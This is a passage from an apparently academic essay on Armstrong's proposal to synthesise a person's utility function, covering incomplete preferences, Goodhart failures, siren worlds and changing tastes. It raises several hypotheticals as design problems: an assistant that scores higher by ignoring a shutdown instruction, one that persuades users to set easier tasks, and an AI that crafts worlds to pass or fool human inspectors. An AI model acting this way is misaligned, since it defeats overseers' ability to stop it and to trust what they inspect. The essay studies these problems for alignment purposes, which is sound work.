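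Armstrong's AI would do this, so a narrower version of his argument still holds. It is a reason to give an AI an explicit U_H, but it does not show that every capable AI will have such a function, or that preferences in any other form must be unstable. AI Impacts maintains that the coherence arguments still create some pressure towards pursuing goals. Training may add to this pressure, since developers usually reward results, and an AI that keeps cycling through the same options achieves few.

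### Neither better, worse nor equal

Suppose Maya could become an accountant or a skydiving instructor, and after long thought she prefers neither. Then the accountancy firm offers another £500 a year. Maya prefers this to the firm's original offer, but she still doesn't prefer it to skydiving. If the two careers had been equally good for her, the extra £500 would have made her prefer accountancy, so they were not equally good, even though she preferred neither.

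This is the small-improvement argument. An inability to detect small differences, such as one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, would not easily explain Maya's indecision. She notices the £500 without difficulty, and a rise of several thousand pounds also left her undecided.

In *The possibility of parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) uses these two careers to argue for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". To show that the careers are comparable at all, she uses a chaining argument. Skydiving is clearly better than an accounting job that pays almost nothing, so those two careers are comparable. If no small change in one respect can make comparable careers incomparable, they must still be comparable after the accountant's pay has risen in small steps to an ordinary level.

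Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the paradox in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. If "comparable" is vague, many harmless steps can add up to a real change. If it is precise, Elson thinks the argument either assumes its conclusion or will not persuade anyone who doubts it. *Parity and Comparability* also challenges this step. The small-improvement argument does not depend on this step, and whether the careers are on a par or incomparable, a single utility function cannot represent Maya's attitude.

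A single function could still represent Maya's preferences if she merely did not know which career she preferred. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang denies that her own examples are cases of ignorance, but an AI will meet both kinds of case. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences. Some have one right answer, which reflection or more information would reveal. Others could be filled in several ways, and some cannot be filled at all, as when someone cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Asking more questions might help with the first kind, but it would not reveal an answer to the last.

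Maya's incomplete preferences could apparently cost her money too. She might swap the better-paid accounting job for skydiving, then swap skydiving for the original accounting job, which pays £500 a year less. She has no preference against either swap. *Beyond Preferences* describes a defence from work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen: never accept something worse than an option you have already turned down. Maya would then refuse the last swap, because she had given up the better-paid job. She can follow this rule without filling the gaps in her preferences, though she has to remember her past options.

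This weakens the argument from stability, because an agent can keep incomplete preferences without losing anything. *There are no coherence theorems* also disputes the claim that agents without a utility function must waste resources.

### Where preferences come from

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects more broadly that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from values and reasons. On its account, a person first evaluates the options by each value that seems relevant, then weighs those evaluations against one another as far as they can, and then decides. Its example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may fully understand both options and still have no way to weigh one against the other.

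A single scale leaves out the reasons for a person's preferences. Suppose two people both give staying in their country a slightly higher number than leaving, one because she values political freedom and the other because he dreads moving. If the government became authoritarian, only she would lose her reason to stay. An AI that knew only the numbers could not predict this. The paper argues that without knowing people's reasons, we are unlikely to extend their preferences to new options in ways they would endorse.

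This criticism applies less to Armstrong's procedure than to ordinary reward models, because the procedure begins with separate partial preferences. An AI could keep those alongside U_H and consult them when something new came up. However, U_H also needs exchange rates between all of a person's values. According to *Beyond Preferences*, people often trade values off within one context, such as their role as a parent or a worker, but have no rates that apply everywhere.

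The paper therefore suggests AI systems whose preferences are complete only within a context. An assistant that adds up rewards across all its conversations has a reason to persuade users to set it easier tasks. If it has no preference between one sequence of tasks and another, it has no such reason but can still do each task well. The paper concedes that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

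It also proposes that an AI should instead follow standards that suit its role and that everyone affected has negotiated, and that a personal assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. This seems right about much of what we want from an assistant, such as honesty. But a good assistant has to know what its user wants, so it still needs some summary of that person's preferences.

### Sets, vectors and partial orders

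A **partial order** ranks some pairs of worlds and leaves the others unranked. Armstrong's preorders of July 2019 already allowed such gaps, which his synthesis later fills, for example by giving unlinked sets of outcomes the same average. But a bare list of comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance about new cases, as *Beyond Preferences* points out, so a useful alternative has to be more compact.

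One candidate is a **set of utility functions**, in which one option counts as at least as good as another only if every function agrees. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, explains that if the number of basic outcomes is finite, such a set can represent the preferences of anyone who satisfies all the axioms except completeness. If completeness holds too, the set reduces to a single function.

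In the choice about emigrating, suppose staying scores 9 for freedom and 3 for security, while moving scores 2 and 9. The person's judgements show only that freedom should get between 40% and 60% of the weight. The last column shows what happens if staying becomes slightly safer, raising its security score to 3.5.

| Weight on freedom | Stay | Move | Stay, slightly safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.4 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
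| 50% | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.25 |
| 60% | 6.6 | 4.8 | 6.8 |

An AI with a single function might use the middle row and conclude that the person prefers to stay. If it gave freedom a weight of 45% instead, it would conclude that the person prefers to move, by 5.85 to 5.7. The set leaves the choice open because some of its functions rank staying higher and others rank moving higher. It also reproduces the small-improvement pattern, since every function ranks the safer version of staying above the original, but some still rank moving above the safer version. If the person later made clear that freedom deserved at least half the weight, every remaining function would rank staying above moving.

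A **vector of utilities** keeps a separate score for each value and does not weight them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes this and considers two rules for narrowing down the options. The first keeps every option that no other option beats on all the scores, and the second keeps only options that come top on at least one score. If three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the first rule keeps all three and the second drops (4, 4), the compromise. The first rule seems safer for most people's preferences, because they often want a compromise.

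Comparing vectors of scores can leave too many choices open. In one of the paper's examples, an option with scores of 9.47 and 3.05 is compared with one with scores of 9.1 and 8.88. Neither scores higher on both, so the choice stays open, even though the first option would have the higher total only if the first score had more than 94% of the weight. The set of weights in the emigration example would settle the choice in favour of the second option. A set of weights can therefore use partial knowledge about how someone trades off their values, which a plain vector ignores.

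In that example, the AI learns the scores from a simulated person who can select both options when neither is better. From 100 choices among 60 options, it recovered two hidden utility functions well enough to reproduce the choices. It could recover only how each function ranks the options, not how far apart their scores are, so an AI would need more evidence before it could add the scores together.

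The "non-Archimedean" part of the proposal deals with values that take absolute priority. On an Archimedean scale, enough small gains always outweigh a large one. Suppose an assistant gets 100 points for obeying an instruction to shut down, and 10 for each task it could complete by ignoring it. With 11 tasks waiting, it scores higher by disobeying. An infinite bonus for obeying would not help, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 20, so the assistant could no longer tell good work from bad.

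Benavoli and colleagues instead compare lists of numbers in dictionary order. The first number records whether the assistant followed the shutdown instruction, and the second records how well it did its tasks. The second number matters only when the first numbers are equal, so (1, 0) beats (0, 1,000,000).

Giving one value absolute priority works for a clear instruction but is risky for human values in general. As the paper acknowledges, driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so an AI that gave "do not kill" absolute priority might refuse to drive anywhere. Almost every action slightly changes the probability of something terrible, so the top value could determine nearly every choice. When people say nothing could outweigh a value, an AI should probably give that value a very high but finite weight, unless there is good evidence that they mean it literally.

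### Does an agent have to choose anyway?

The obvious reply in favour of a single function is that an agent must act whether or not it has a complete ranking. If Maya's assistant has to respond to her two job offers today, it must either accept one or let both lapse, which may be worse than taking either.

But the assistant can often ask Maya, or leave things as they are. Benavoli and colleagues model this as a game in which a robot can carry out a new plan, keep the status quo, or ask the person, who can reject the plan. Asking is always optimal if the person is rational and the robot is uncertain what they want, and never optimal if the person makes random mistakes and the robot is certain what they want. In 1,000 simulated cases, a robot that used only its best estimate of the person's utility, with no measure of uncertainty, never asked.

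Forcing people to choose between options they cannot compare makes this worse, because it makes them look prone to error, which gives an overconfident robot less reason to consult them. The paper shows that if people can answer "neither" and the robot uses a vector of utilities, asking a rational person is never a clearly worse option. This is a good reason for developers to let people leave comparisons open when collecting preference data.

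Uncertainty over single functions would not be enough by itself. An AI that was unsure whether Maya preferred accounting might gather evidence until it decided that she did, and then steer her towards that career. *Beyond Preferences* argues that if she has no preference yet, the AI should let her form one herself. Asking her may still influence her, as the experiments on framing suggest, but the AI would have no preferred outcome to steer her towards.

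Leaving things as they are favours the person's current situation, which may be bad. In the emigration example, it means staying. But it does help with stability. If an AI with a set of functions may take any action that is best according to at least one of them, it could rewrite itself to maximise that function alone. If it changes itself only when the change is an improvement according to every function, it will usually keep the whole set. A set is also about as portable as a single function, so neither of Armstrong's reasons clearly rules out using a set.

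In an emergency the AI may be unable to ask or wait. Danan describes a two-stage procedure for reaching a decision. It was developed for groups but also applies to one person's competing values. The AI first looks for an option that every function supports. If there is none, it uses a rule that always gives an answer, such as choosing the option whose lowest score is highest. In the emigration example, staying never scores below 5.4 and moving can score as low as 4.8, so this rule selects staying. The fallback rule violates the independence axiom, and its answer depends on how the AI scales the scores. The AI should therefore record the choice as a decision made under pressure, not as evidence of what the person prefers.

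## What makes a synthesis adequate?

Somebody has to judge whether an AI's summary of a person's preferences is good enough, whether it is a single utility function or a set of them. Armstrong's *Resolving human values* sets two conditions. The result must not lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values. Anything the person values strongly, including a strong meta-preference, must also strongly influence the result unless their other values firmly oppose it.

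A function can meet either condition and fail the other. Suppose someone cares a great deal about gardening. A function that ignored gardening might still lead to a healthy life among friends, which would not be a disaster but would neglect a strong value. Another function might give gardening enough weight but rank a bizarre world highest, because the AI made a mistake when it extended the person's preferences to unfamiliar cases.

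Armstrong does not define "disastrous", and points out that a full definition could itself serve as a utility function. He does distinguish between two things people might mean by it, losing something they value greatly and getting a future far short of the best possible one. Someone who maximised utility would mind both equally if the shortfall in utility were the same, but Armstrong thinks most people mind the loss much more. Few would accept a vicious totalitarian takeover in exchange for longer lives and higher incomes. Wei Dai answered that this did not seem true of him, and Armstrong replied that Dai might not be the most typical person. For someone like Dai, a pleasant future that wasted most of its potential could be a disaster, so the same future might be adequate for one person and not for another.

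### Adequate or elegant

Armstrong contrasts adequacy with elegance. Hedonic utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by total pleasure minus total pain, is elegant and complete, so an AI could apply it anywhere. But suppose a drug kept every member of a family in bliss, each convinced that the others were thriving, though they never met or spoke again. Hedonic utilitarianism ranks this above ordinary family life, with its worries and quarrels. Most parents would call it a terrible loss, because they want to know their children, not just feel as if they do. For them, the theory fails both of Armstrong's conditions.

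Hedonic utilitarianism might suit a person who sincerely wants to be a hedonic utilitarian, because that strong meta-preference would move U_H towards the theory. Armstrong objects only to designers who build its simplicity in for everyone. He told the Future of Life Institute that the risk of losing a valuable preference seems much greater to him than any gain in elegance.

For the same reason, he wants only a weak regulariser, the part of a learning method that penalises complicated answers. Engineers normally find the right strength by experiment. They can check, for example, whether a chess program wins more games after they change the penalty. But nobody has a list of correct human preferences to compare U_H with, so even with more data, they could not tell whether a stronger penalty had removed noise or something the person cared about.

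### Judging preferences by preferences

U_H should contain everything the person cares about. If it does, a world that it ranks highly cannot be a disaster by the person's own values, so the condition about disasters seems to add nothing. Anyone who still considers such a world a disaster must be using a standard that the synthesis left out, which raises the question of why they didn't include it.

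Armstrong agrees that most standards belong inside the synthesis, where they protect it from errors. An AI might combine someone's preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth, extrapolate them badly, and conclude that killing everyone would be best. A strong general preference against killing everyone would count against that conclusion.

But he thinks that some standards do not fit. Partial preferences are about situations, whereas a fear that the synthesis will produce something attractive and horrible is about the process. Another of his examples is an argument that having incoherent preferences does people little harm. If the argument is sound, designers can follow the details of people's judgements closely without much fear of overfitting. They could add a meta-preference for "more overfitting", but they want this only if the argument holds, and the synthesis has no good way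 to assess whether it does.

This circularity is less serious than it looks, because people can check a summary of their values against those same values and still find errors. Someone who dictates a will and then reads the draft judges it by the same wishes that they based it on, and may still find that the lawyer has left out a grandchild. Similarly, checking U_H could reveal a missing preference, a misunderstood word or a bad extrapolation, but it could reveal that the person's wishes were mistaken only if they conflicted with another of that person's wishes.

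Somebody also has to choose the standards for the check, usually the designers. Armstrong wants them either to let the person's own views override theirs or to recognise that they are imposing their judgement, which he thinks may be unavoidable. He would use only a few such standards, and would test the procedure in complicated toy environments to see whether it behaved as expected. A "last judge" could also inspect the final result and veto it before the AI acts on it. Armstrong considers this a sensible precaution, especially if an error would do more harm than perfection would do good.

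### Worlds that pass inspection

A last judge can reject only what looks bad. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong (2014) imagines an evil AI that is restricted to designing future worlds for people to inspect. It must honestly carry out any design they approve, so it can do harm only through its choice of designs. It offers a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides immense suffering in details that no inspector will reach. This is possible because a future universe is far more complicated than anyone's methods of checking it.

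If siren worlds are possible, an unlimited search for the world that best passes inspection can find them without an evil AI's help. Such a search is even more likely to find what Armstrong calls marketing worlds, which are optimised to impress the inspector but contain no deliberately hidden evil. He compares a population of happy, independent people with a population of puppets. Whoever controls the puppets can make them score higher on any measure of apparent happiness, because happy people do not spend all their time demonstrating that they are happy. Extra checks do not help much, because if a world has to pass a summary, an automated test and a human inspector, the search will find worlds that are good at passing all three.

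Armstrong's remedy is to search less hard. Suppose that one acceptable-looking world in a billion is a marketing world, and that marketing worlds always score highest. Picking an acceptable-looking world at random gives a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a marketing world. Picking the highest-scoring of a thousand raises the chance to about one in a million, and picking the highest-scoring of a trillion makes it almost certain.

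A random search through all possible worlds may find nothing good if it is too small. Armstrong therefore suggests limiting the search to realistic choices. Twenty-five important yes-or-no decisions lead to 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, possible futures. These are more likely to include a good one than the same number of random worlds, and there are probably too few of them to include a marketing world. The method fails if one of the decisions is to switch on an AI that is trying to impress the inspectors.

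A last judge is therefore useful against accidental errors but weak against anything selected for winning the judge's approval. If the AI automatically revised U_H after every veto until the judge approved, it would be selecting for approval in this way. It would be safer for people to treat even one veto as a sign of a fault in the procedure, and to find that fault.

U_H has an advantage over an inspector because it scores the whole world, not just the impression the world makes. If suffering lowers U_H, the siren world would score higher without its hidden suffering, so the AI has no reason to include it. This works only if the person's concept of suffering, as the AI has extended it, applies to whatever is hidden.

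An indescribable hellworld, which is terrible by someone's values although nobody could explain to them what was wrong with it, would be harder to avoid. Armstrong has argued that such a world is probably impossible. This is plausible if preferences are thoughts that people can have, because a terrible world would then violate some of them, and somebody could say which. It is less clear if the harm consists of millions of tiny departures from what the person wants, none of which they would mind on its own. Armstrong thinks it much more likely that people are uncertain about their values in ways that nobody can yet imagine, and that an AI's model of their uncertainty would leave these out.

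### Is a rough approximation safe?

An AI could only approximate U_H. Armstrong expects any practical version to differ greatly from U_H by most formal measures, but argues that it would still avoid terrible outcomes. He imagines an AI that ends all meaningful contact between people because contact sometimes causes pain. Humans can easily see that most people's preferences would not endorse total loneliness, and Armstrong concludes that a very intelligent AI could see this too and would avoid the mistake. He finds it hard to think of a failure that people would clearly recognise and a clever AI would miss.

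One commenter had understood the synthesis to be a separate algorithm whose output people would give to the AI, so that the AI's intelligence could not improve the synthesis. Armstrong explained that he was assuming a good definition of U_H and an AI that tried to approximate it. When the commenter asked how anyone would tell an AI to do that, Armstrong answered that they would give it a grounding for its symbols, a definition of what they wanted, and a list of valid ways to approximate it. The commenter then asked how anyone could be confident that the definition captured what people care about. Armstrong pointed to the rest of his agenda and said that both questions needed more research.

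The argument therefore depends on what the AI is trying to maximise. An AI that simply maximises its approximation of U_H may understand that people would hate a lonely world and create one anyway, just as a tax adviser may know what a law was meant to prevent and still use the loophole. An AI that is trying to maximise U_H itself, and treats the approximation as its best estimate so far, has a reason to correct the estimate. Armstrong's claim is persuasive for this second kind of AI, but building one requires a definition of U_H precise enough for a machine to aim at.

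The claim also covers only failures that people would recognise. Armstrong warns that designers who fix every problem they can think of may be left with the ones they could not have predicted. He has called ending up with a series of such fixes his greatest fear for the project. To avoid this, he would tell the AI the reason for each fix. For example, what people say they want is poor evidence when they have a reason to lie, because their words then differ from their mental models. An AI that knows this can recognise new situations in which people are likely to lie, which it could not do from a list of past lies.

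### Does accounting for uncertainty prevent Goodhart failures?

Even small errors in U_H could matter if an AI maximised it very hard. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways in which this happens:

- **Regressional.** The option with the highest estimated value is likely to be one whose value the AI has overestimated.
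- **Extremal.** The measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases, but the highest-scoring cases are not ordinary.
- **Causal.** The measure goes up and down with the goal, but raising the measure does not raise the goal.
- **Adversarial.** Somebody else exploits the measure for their own purposes.

In 2019, Armstrong argued that an AI can avoid Goodhart problems by accounting properly for its uncertainty about what people want. In one of his examples, a robot can move left or right and earns a point for every turn it spends on the correct square. It thinks there is a 50.1% chance that the left square is correct. Its best policy is to go left and stay there, even though the other square is almost as likely to be correct. Armstrong thinks such single-mindedness alarms us in an AI because we know something that the AI does not. For example, we might know that losing any one of our main values would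 be terrible, and an AI that knew this would hedge.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski disagreed in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He saw no reason why maximising an average of several functions should be safe if maximising one that is not quite right is dangerous. Suppose an AI maximises the weighted average of candidate functions that each run from 0 to 1. If the true function has a weight w of more than 1/2, the AI will never choose an outcome that scores 0 by it. Such an outcome can average at most 1 − w, whereas an outcome that scores 1 by the true function averages at least w.

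That guarantee no longer holds if the true function's weight is below 1/2. At a weight of 0.4, for example, an outcome that scores 0 by the true function and 1 by all the others averages 0.6, so it beats an outcome that scores 0.55 by every function. Demski accepted that plausible candidates would usually overlap, since they all have to fit the same evidence about the person. But he expected a powerful search to go beyond familiar outcomes, where the candidates agree, to strange ones where some of them give extremely high scores.

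He also pointed out that Bayesian methods usually need at least one of the candidates to be correct, and he doubted that people have a true utility function. Armstrong replied that a constructive procedure avoids this problem. U_H is whatever the procedure produces, so it is among the possibilities if the set is large enough. This answers the doubt about whether a true function exists. It helps less in practice, because an AI that can only approximate U_H may not have it on its list of candidates.

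Armstrong also objected that the threshold of 1/2 matters only if value is lost gradually. If the true function instead drops to −10 when something essential disappears, the outcome that averaged 0.6 now averages 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 1 = −3.4, so the AI avoids it. Demski agreed that knowing about such drops would help, but was not sure it would fully solve the problem. He also mentioned raising each candidate's score to the power of its weight and multiplying the results, so that an outcome scored 0 by any candidate gets 0 overall. He expected this rule to have its own problems. An obvious one is that a wrong candidate with a tiny weight could veto any outcome.

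Another reader thought the AI would check with a person first if a plan scored very badly on even one plausible function. Demski replied that further questions would eventually not be worth asking, and that the remaining functions might differ in ways the AI could not test. The AI would then put its full effort into maximising a mixture of those functions.

He was more optimistic about quantilisation, in which an AI chooses at random from, say, the top 1% of a range of fairly ordinary plans instead of taking the best plan it can find. The more certain the AI is about the goal, the smaller the percentage it can safely use. The approach resembles Armstrong's earlier advice to search less hard for good worlds.

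In the *AISC team report* (2023), a group from AI Safety Camp took a position between Armstrong's and Demski's. The group thought that an AI whose beliefs perfectly captured all the available information about its goals would avoid Goodhart's law as far as its knowledge allowed, but that no real AI could have such beliefs. It is hard to specify the starting assumptions and to do the calculations, and the actions that look best are usually far from the cases for which the designers have data. Armstrong seems right about the ideal AI, but Demski's view seems right for any AI that someone might actually build.

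### When maximising a measure does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) examines when maximising a simplified measure makes things worse. In his main example, the value of the world is happiness plus beauty. Resources are limited, so the amount of happiness, x, and the amount of beauty, y, must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Each extra unit of either therefore uses twice as much of the resources as the one before. An AI can measure only happiness, so it maximises that. The table shows one route it might take, starting with 3 units of each.

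| Happiness | Beauty | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Value rises while there are spare resources, then falls as the AI gives up beauty for smaller and smaller gains in happiness. Neth notes that Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in a 2023 experiment where AI systems maximised a learned reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that, in models like this one, maximising a measure drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level. Neth adds that the world ends up worse than it started if some omitted feature begins above its minimum and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point. This condition holds for a start at 3 and 3 but not for a start at 2 and 2, which has a value of 4 and from which even the crude measure leads to an improvement.

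For U_H, the omitted features would be preferences that none of the hypothetical questions revealed. An AI that maximises U_H may entirely sacrifice something the person values if U_H leaves it out, so the condition about strong values matters for more than fairness to the person.

Neth considers several remedies and finds problems with all of them. The most modest is to stop maximising when things start to get worse, then look for a better measure. People would only have to notice whether life is improving, not measure exactly how good it is. But they may not notice a decline in a marketing world, and the remedy also depends on the AI letting them stop it.

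*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* (2026) argues that a measure stops being useful when changes that improve it no longer improve the goal, and that the correlation between the two is not the relevant test. A version of U_H that accurately predicted someone's past judgements could fail in this way if the changes it recommended were unlike anything the person had judged. Designers would have to test whether people prefer the changes it recommends.

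### How much do design choices matter?

Armstrong's procedure involves many choices that designers could reasonably make differently, such as how to scale preferences and how much weight to give the standard method. He does not expect every version to produce the same function, but hopes that they will all avoid disaster. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he imagined someone who gives equal weight to the total wellbeing in the world and to the average wellbeing per person. A powerful AI that used weights of 45% and 55% instead might create a very different future, which would look bad to anyone who insisted on exactly 50% each. But people's views are not that precise, so Armstrong argues that if this person finds an even split acceptable, a 45–55 split should be acceptable too.

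Neth's example can be used to test this reasoning. Happiness and beauty should count equally, and the best possible total is 6.64. An AI that used the wrong weights would do as follows:

| Weight on beauty compared with happiness | Value achieved |
|---|---|
| Equal | 6.64 |
| 45 to 55 | 6.63 |
| Half | 6.47 |
| None | 4.25 |

Giving beauty half the weight it deserves loses less than 3% of the achievable value, while leaving it out loses 36%. This supports Armstrong's view that designers should worry more about leaving out a preference than about weighting it precisely.

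However, the result depends on each further gain in a value taking more resources than the last. If happiness and beauty competed for ten units of a resource, and every unit added the same amount to either, an AI that weighted them 55 to 45 would use all ten for happiness. Beauty would get nothing despite having nearly half the weight, which is hard to reconcile with the condition about strong values. Armstrong expects this to be rare, because most preferences have diminishing returns and future resources are vast. At some point it becomes easier to satisfy a neglected preference a little than to add to a well-satisfied one.

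Total wellbeing may be an exception, since the trillionth happy person adds as much to it as the first. So in Armstrong's example, a small change in weights might matter a great deal, especially to people who feel strongly about population.

All three versions of the sorting robot's function ranked a cube in the right bin above an egg in the right bin, but its conveyor-belt values did not survive its meta-preferences. The ranking was supported by strong judgements, and the conveyor-belt values only by weak ones. An AI could look for the same difference in a person's preferences by running the synthesis with several reasonable sets of defaults, then act on the conclusions that stayed the same and treat the others as unsettled.

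### More idealised targets

Some philosophers would consider a person's current preferences the wrong target, however well an AI summarised them. One alternative is reflective equilibrium, the state someone reaches by adjusting their principles and their particular judgements until they fit together. According to ideal-advisor theories, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want for them. Coherent extrapolated volition idealises humanity in a similar way. Armstrong's one-step questions take only the first step of that process.

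Armstrong objects that reflective equilibrium is too easy to reach. Someone who cares about nothing has no conflicts to resolve, and someone with one very simple preference has few. A process that rewards consistency may therefore push people towards fewer values. He would also be suspicious if very different people all reached the same equilibrium, because the process must have thrown away most of what made them different.

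A defender could answer that scientists also start from different beliefs and come to agree, and that we count this in favour of their methods. But scientists are all studying the same world. Whether agreement about values is equally reassuring depends on whether there are moral facts for people to discover, which Armstrong doubts.

Armstrong also worries about repeated idealisation. In a story about "Mahatma Armstrong", he imagines becoming more compassionate, then letting that version of himself choose the next one, and so on. He comes to value insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally removes the humans because they damage mountains. The first version would be horrified by the last, even though each version approves of the next. He suggests preventing this by tying every later version to the original meaning of compassion.

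Ideal-advisor theories face related problems. A being that knew everything relevant might be so unlike the person that its advice would make no sense to them. The order in which it learned things might also affect its values, as the order in which we read books and make friends affects ours. Somebody would have to choose an order, and asking the ideal advisor to choose would be circular.

Armstrong's procedure leaves room for idealisation if the person wants it. Dai asked how this would work for the philosopher William MacAskill, who in Dai's view wants to work out his values by doing philosophy. Dai thought the AI would have to learn to do philosophy too. Armstrong replied that it could simulate MacAskill until the simulated MacAskill thought he had found a good method, or look for a description of a method that MacAskill would accept. But Armstrong expected his own procedure to produce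 something less satisfying. He thought MacAskill would see why somebody had built it, but would find parts of it ad hoc and the whole less coherent than he would like.

Armstrong counts that result as adequate. It may avoid disaster, but whether it meets the condition about strong values is less clear. If someone's strongest wish is to follow philosophical arguments wherever they lead, a patchwork they only half accept may not give that wish enough influence.

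### False beliefs and cruel values

U_H corrects some of a person's mistakes. If someone wants to protect trees because they believe that trees can think, the AI records the preference as "if trees could think, I would want to protect them". Since trees cannot think, the preference has no effect on how the AI treats them. If the person also loves forests for their beauty, that preference remains.

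Correcting a belief does not always determine what the person should want instead. *Resolving human values* describes someone who thinks it is acceptable to eat pigs but wrong to "defile" the human body with liposuction, because they believe humans have souls and pigs do not. If they stopped believing this, they might decide that what matters is a complex mind that can suffer, and stop eating pigs. They might decide that defilement makes no sense and accept all human enhancement. Or they might keep both opinions and defend them as natural and traditional, which Armstrong says often happens when people can no longer justify their values. The AI has to estimate how this person would respond.

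Cruelty is different because it need not rest on a false belief. Someone may understand exactly how much another person is suffering and enjoy it. Armstrong accepts that the U_H of a bigoted, selfish or evil person will be bigoted, selfish or evil.

If U_H is meant only to describe a person's preferences, there is a good case for including the cruel ones. Historians who want to understand a tyrant do not improve the tyrant's motives, and designers who removed every preference they considered wicked would be summarising their own morality. Most cruel people also have other preferences, including shame about their cruelty, and these stay in the function too. Armstrong mentions an altruist with murderous tendencies who could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

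He suggests dealing with the remaining cruelty by removing anti-altruistic preferences when combining different people's functions, but admits that it is hard to say exactly which preferences these are. Enjoying an opponent's defeat at chess seems harmless, whereas wanting to see someone lowered slowly into boiling acid does not, and there are many cases in between.

This answer does not help if an AI serves only one person. The condition about disasters refers to that person's values, so it doesn't protect the people they want to hurt. An assistant that maximised a sadist's U_H could meet both of Armstrong's conditions and still do terrible things. An adequate summary of its owner's preferences would not be an adequate goal for such an assistant without separate limits on how it may treat everyone else.

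Dai further objected that if there are moral truths, cruelty may be as much a mistake as the belief that trees can think, and it seems arbitrary to correct only one of them. He also thought that many people reason so poorly about values that an AI should protect them from their own methods. Armstrong said he would give such people's ordinary preferences more weight than their meta-preferences. He would also defer to a moral theory if somebody gave him compelling reasons to, but he considered this very unlikely and wanted its supporters to define their terms and start proving their claims.

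## How should the function depend on time?

People's tastes can change overnight and their politics over decades, so a summary of what somebody wants today may serve them badly next year. The t in U_H^t gives the date of the judgements that go into the function, without limiting what those judgements are about. The function scores whole histories, so it can include what the person wants today for their old age as well as what they want for lunch.

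Armstrong drops the t when the date doesn't matter. Someone who would rather not be poisoned on Monday will feel the same on Tuesday, so an AI can use either day's function to protect them. The t matters when using functions from two dates would lead an AI to act differently.

### Apples today, oranges tomorrow

Armstrong gave a simple example of this in 2019. Someone wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly expects to want apples again. Here she is called Nina, and today is Monday. On Monday she gives one point for an apple that day and one for an apple on Tuesday. On Tuesday she gives one point for an orange that day and no longer cares what she ate on Monday. The last column shows the scores under a different set of Monday preferences, with one point for an apple that day and one for eating something different on Tuesday.

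| Monday, then Tuesday | Monday's function | Tuesday's function | Average of both | Monday's function with a wish for variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, apple | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Apple, orange | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Orange, apple | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Orange, orange | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

An assistant that used Monday's function would buy two apples, and Nina would be disappointed on Tuesday. The average doesn't settle which fruit to buy for Tuesday, because it gives her mistaken forecast the same weight as her actual taste. An assistant that used the function in the last column would buy the right fruit for both days, although that function depends only on what she wants on Monday.

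A function with a single date can therefore cope with changing tastes if the person already wants variety, or wants to follow their tastes as they change. Armstrong suggests both possibilities. The AI can then ignore Nina's request for a second apple, because it rests on a false belief about how she will feel. But if Nina wants an apple every day for her health, whatever she feels like eating, she wants help resisting Tuesday's craving for an orange. She would ask for the same two apples in either case, so the AI has to know why she wants them.

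Armstrong accepts that mistakes like Nina's are a strong practical reason to assess preferences over a period rather than at one moment. Gordon Worley raised a more general problem in a comment on *One-step hypothetical preferences*, using the example of a preference for apples that reverses overnight. Worley agreed that adding the circumstances to the description of the preference removes the contradiction, but warned that the missing condition had been easy to overlook and that an AI built on the same formalism might overlook more important ones. Armstrong called this a valid point. The risk of missing a condition is another reason to compare functions from several dates, since a hidden condition may show up only when the circumstances change.

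### How long should the period be?

In January 2020, Armstrong ranked the main *Star Wars* films to show how a person puts a preference ordering together. He was sure that *The Empire Strikes Back* belonged at the top and *The Phantom Menace* at the bottom. He wrote that in another mood he could have ordered the rest quite differently. He would have ranked *Rogue One* higher if he had been thinking about the toll of war, and lower if he had been thinking about the characters' emotional arcs. He also ranked *The Rise of Skywalker* level with *A New Hope*. He really liked it, but felt he couldn't justify a higher place in a list he was going to publish.

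A function built from one evening's judgements would include the whole ranking without showing which parts were settled. If the AI averaged over many evenings, *The Empire Strikes Back* would stay well ahead and *The Phantom Menace* well behind, while the films in the middle would probably have similar scores. The average seems a better summary of what Armstrong thinks of the films.

Moral judgements show a similar pattern. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 participants who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that appeared twice in every session. Participants changed their answers to these repeated pairs 6–20% of the time on average. Their answers were steadier when nearly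 every consideration favoured the same patient than when each patient had several advantages.

The researchers also fitted a model to each participant's choices in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation between time apart and agreement was only −0.12. This suggests that within two weeks, the passage of time explains little of the inconsistency and most of it comes from uncertainty, attention or mood. Averaging over several days would smooth out much of this inconsistency.

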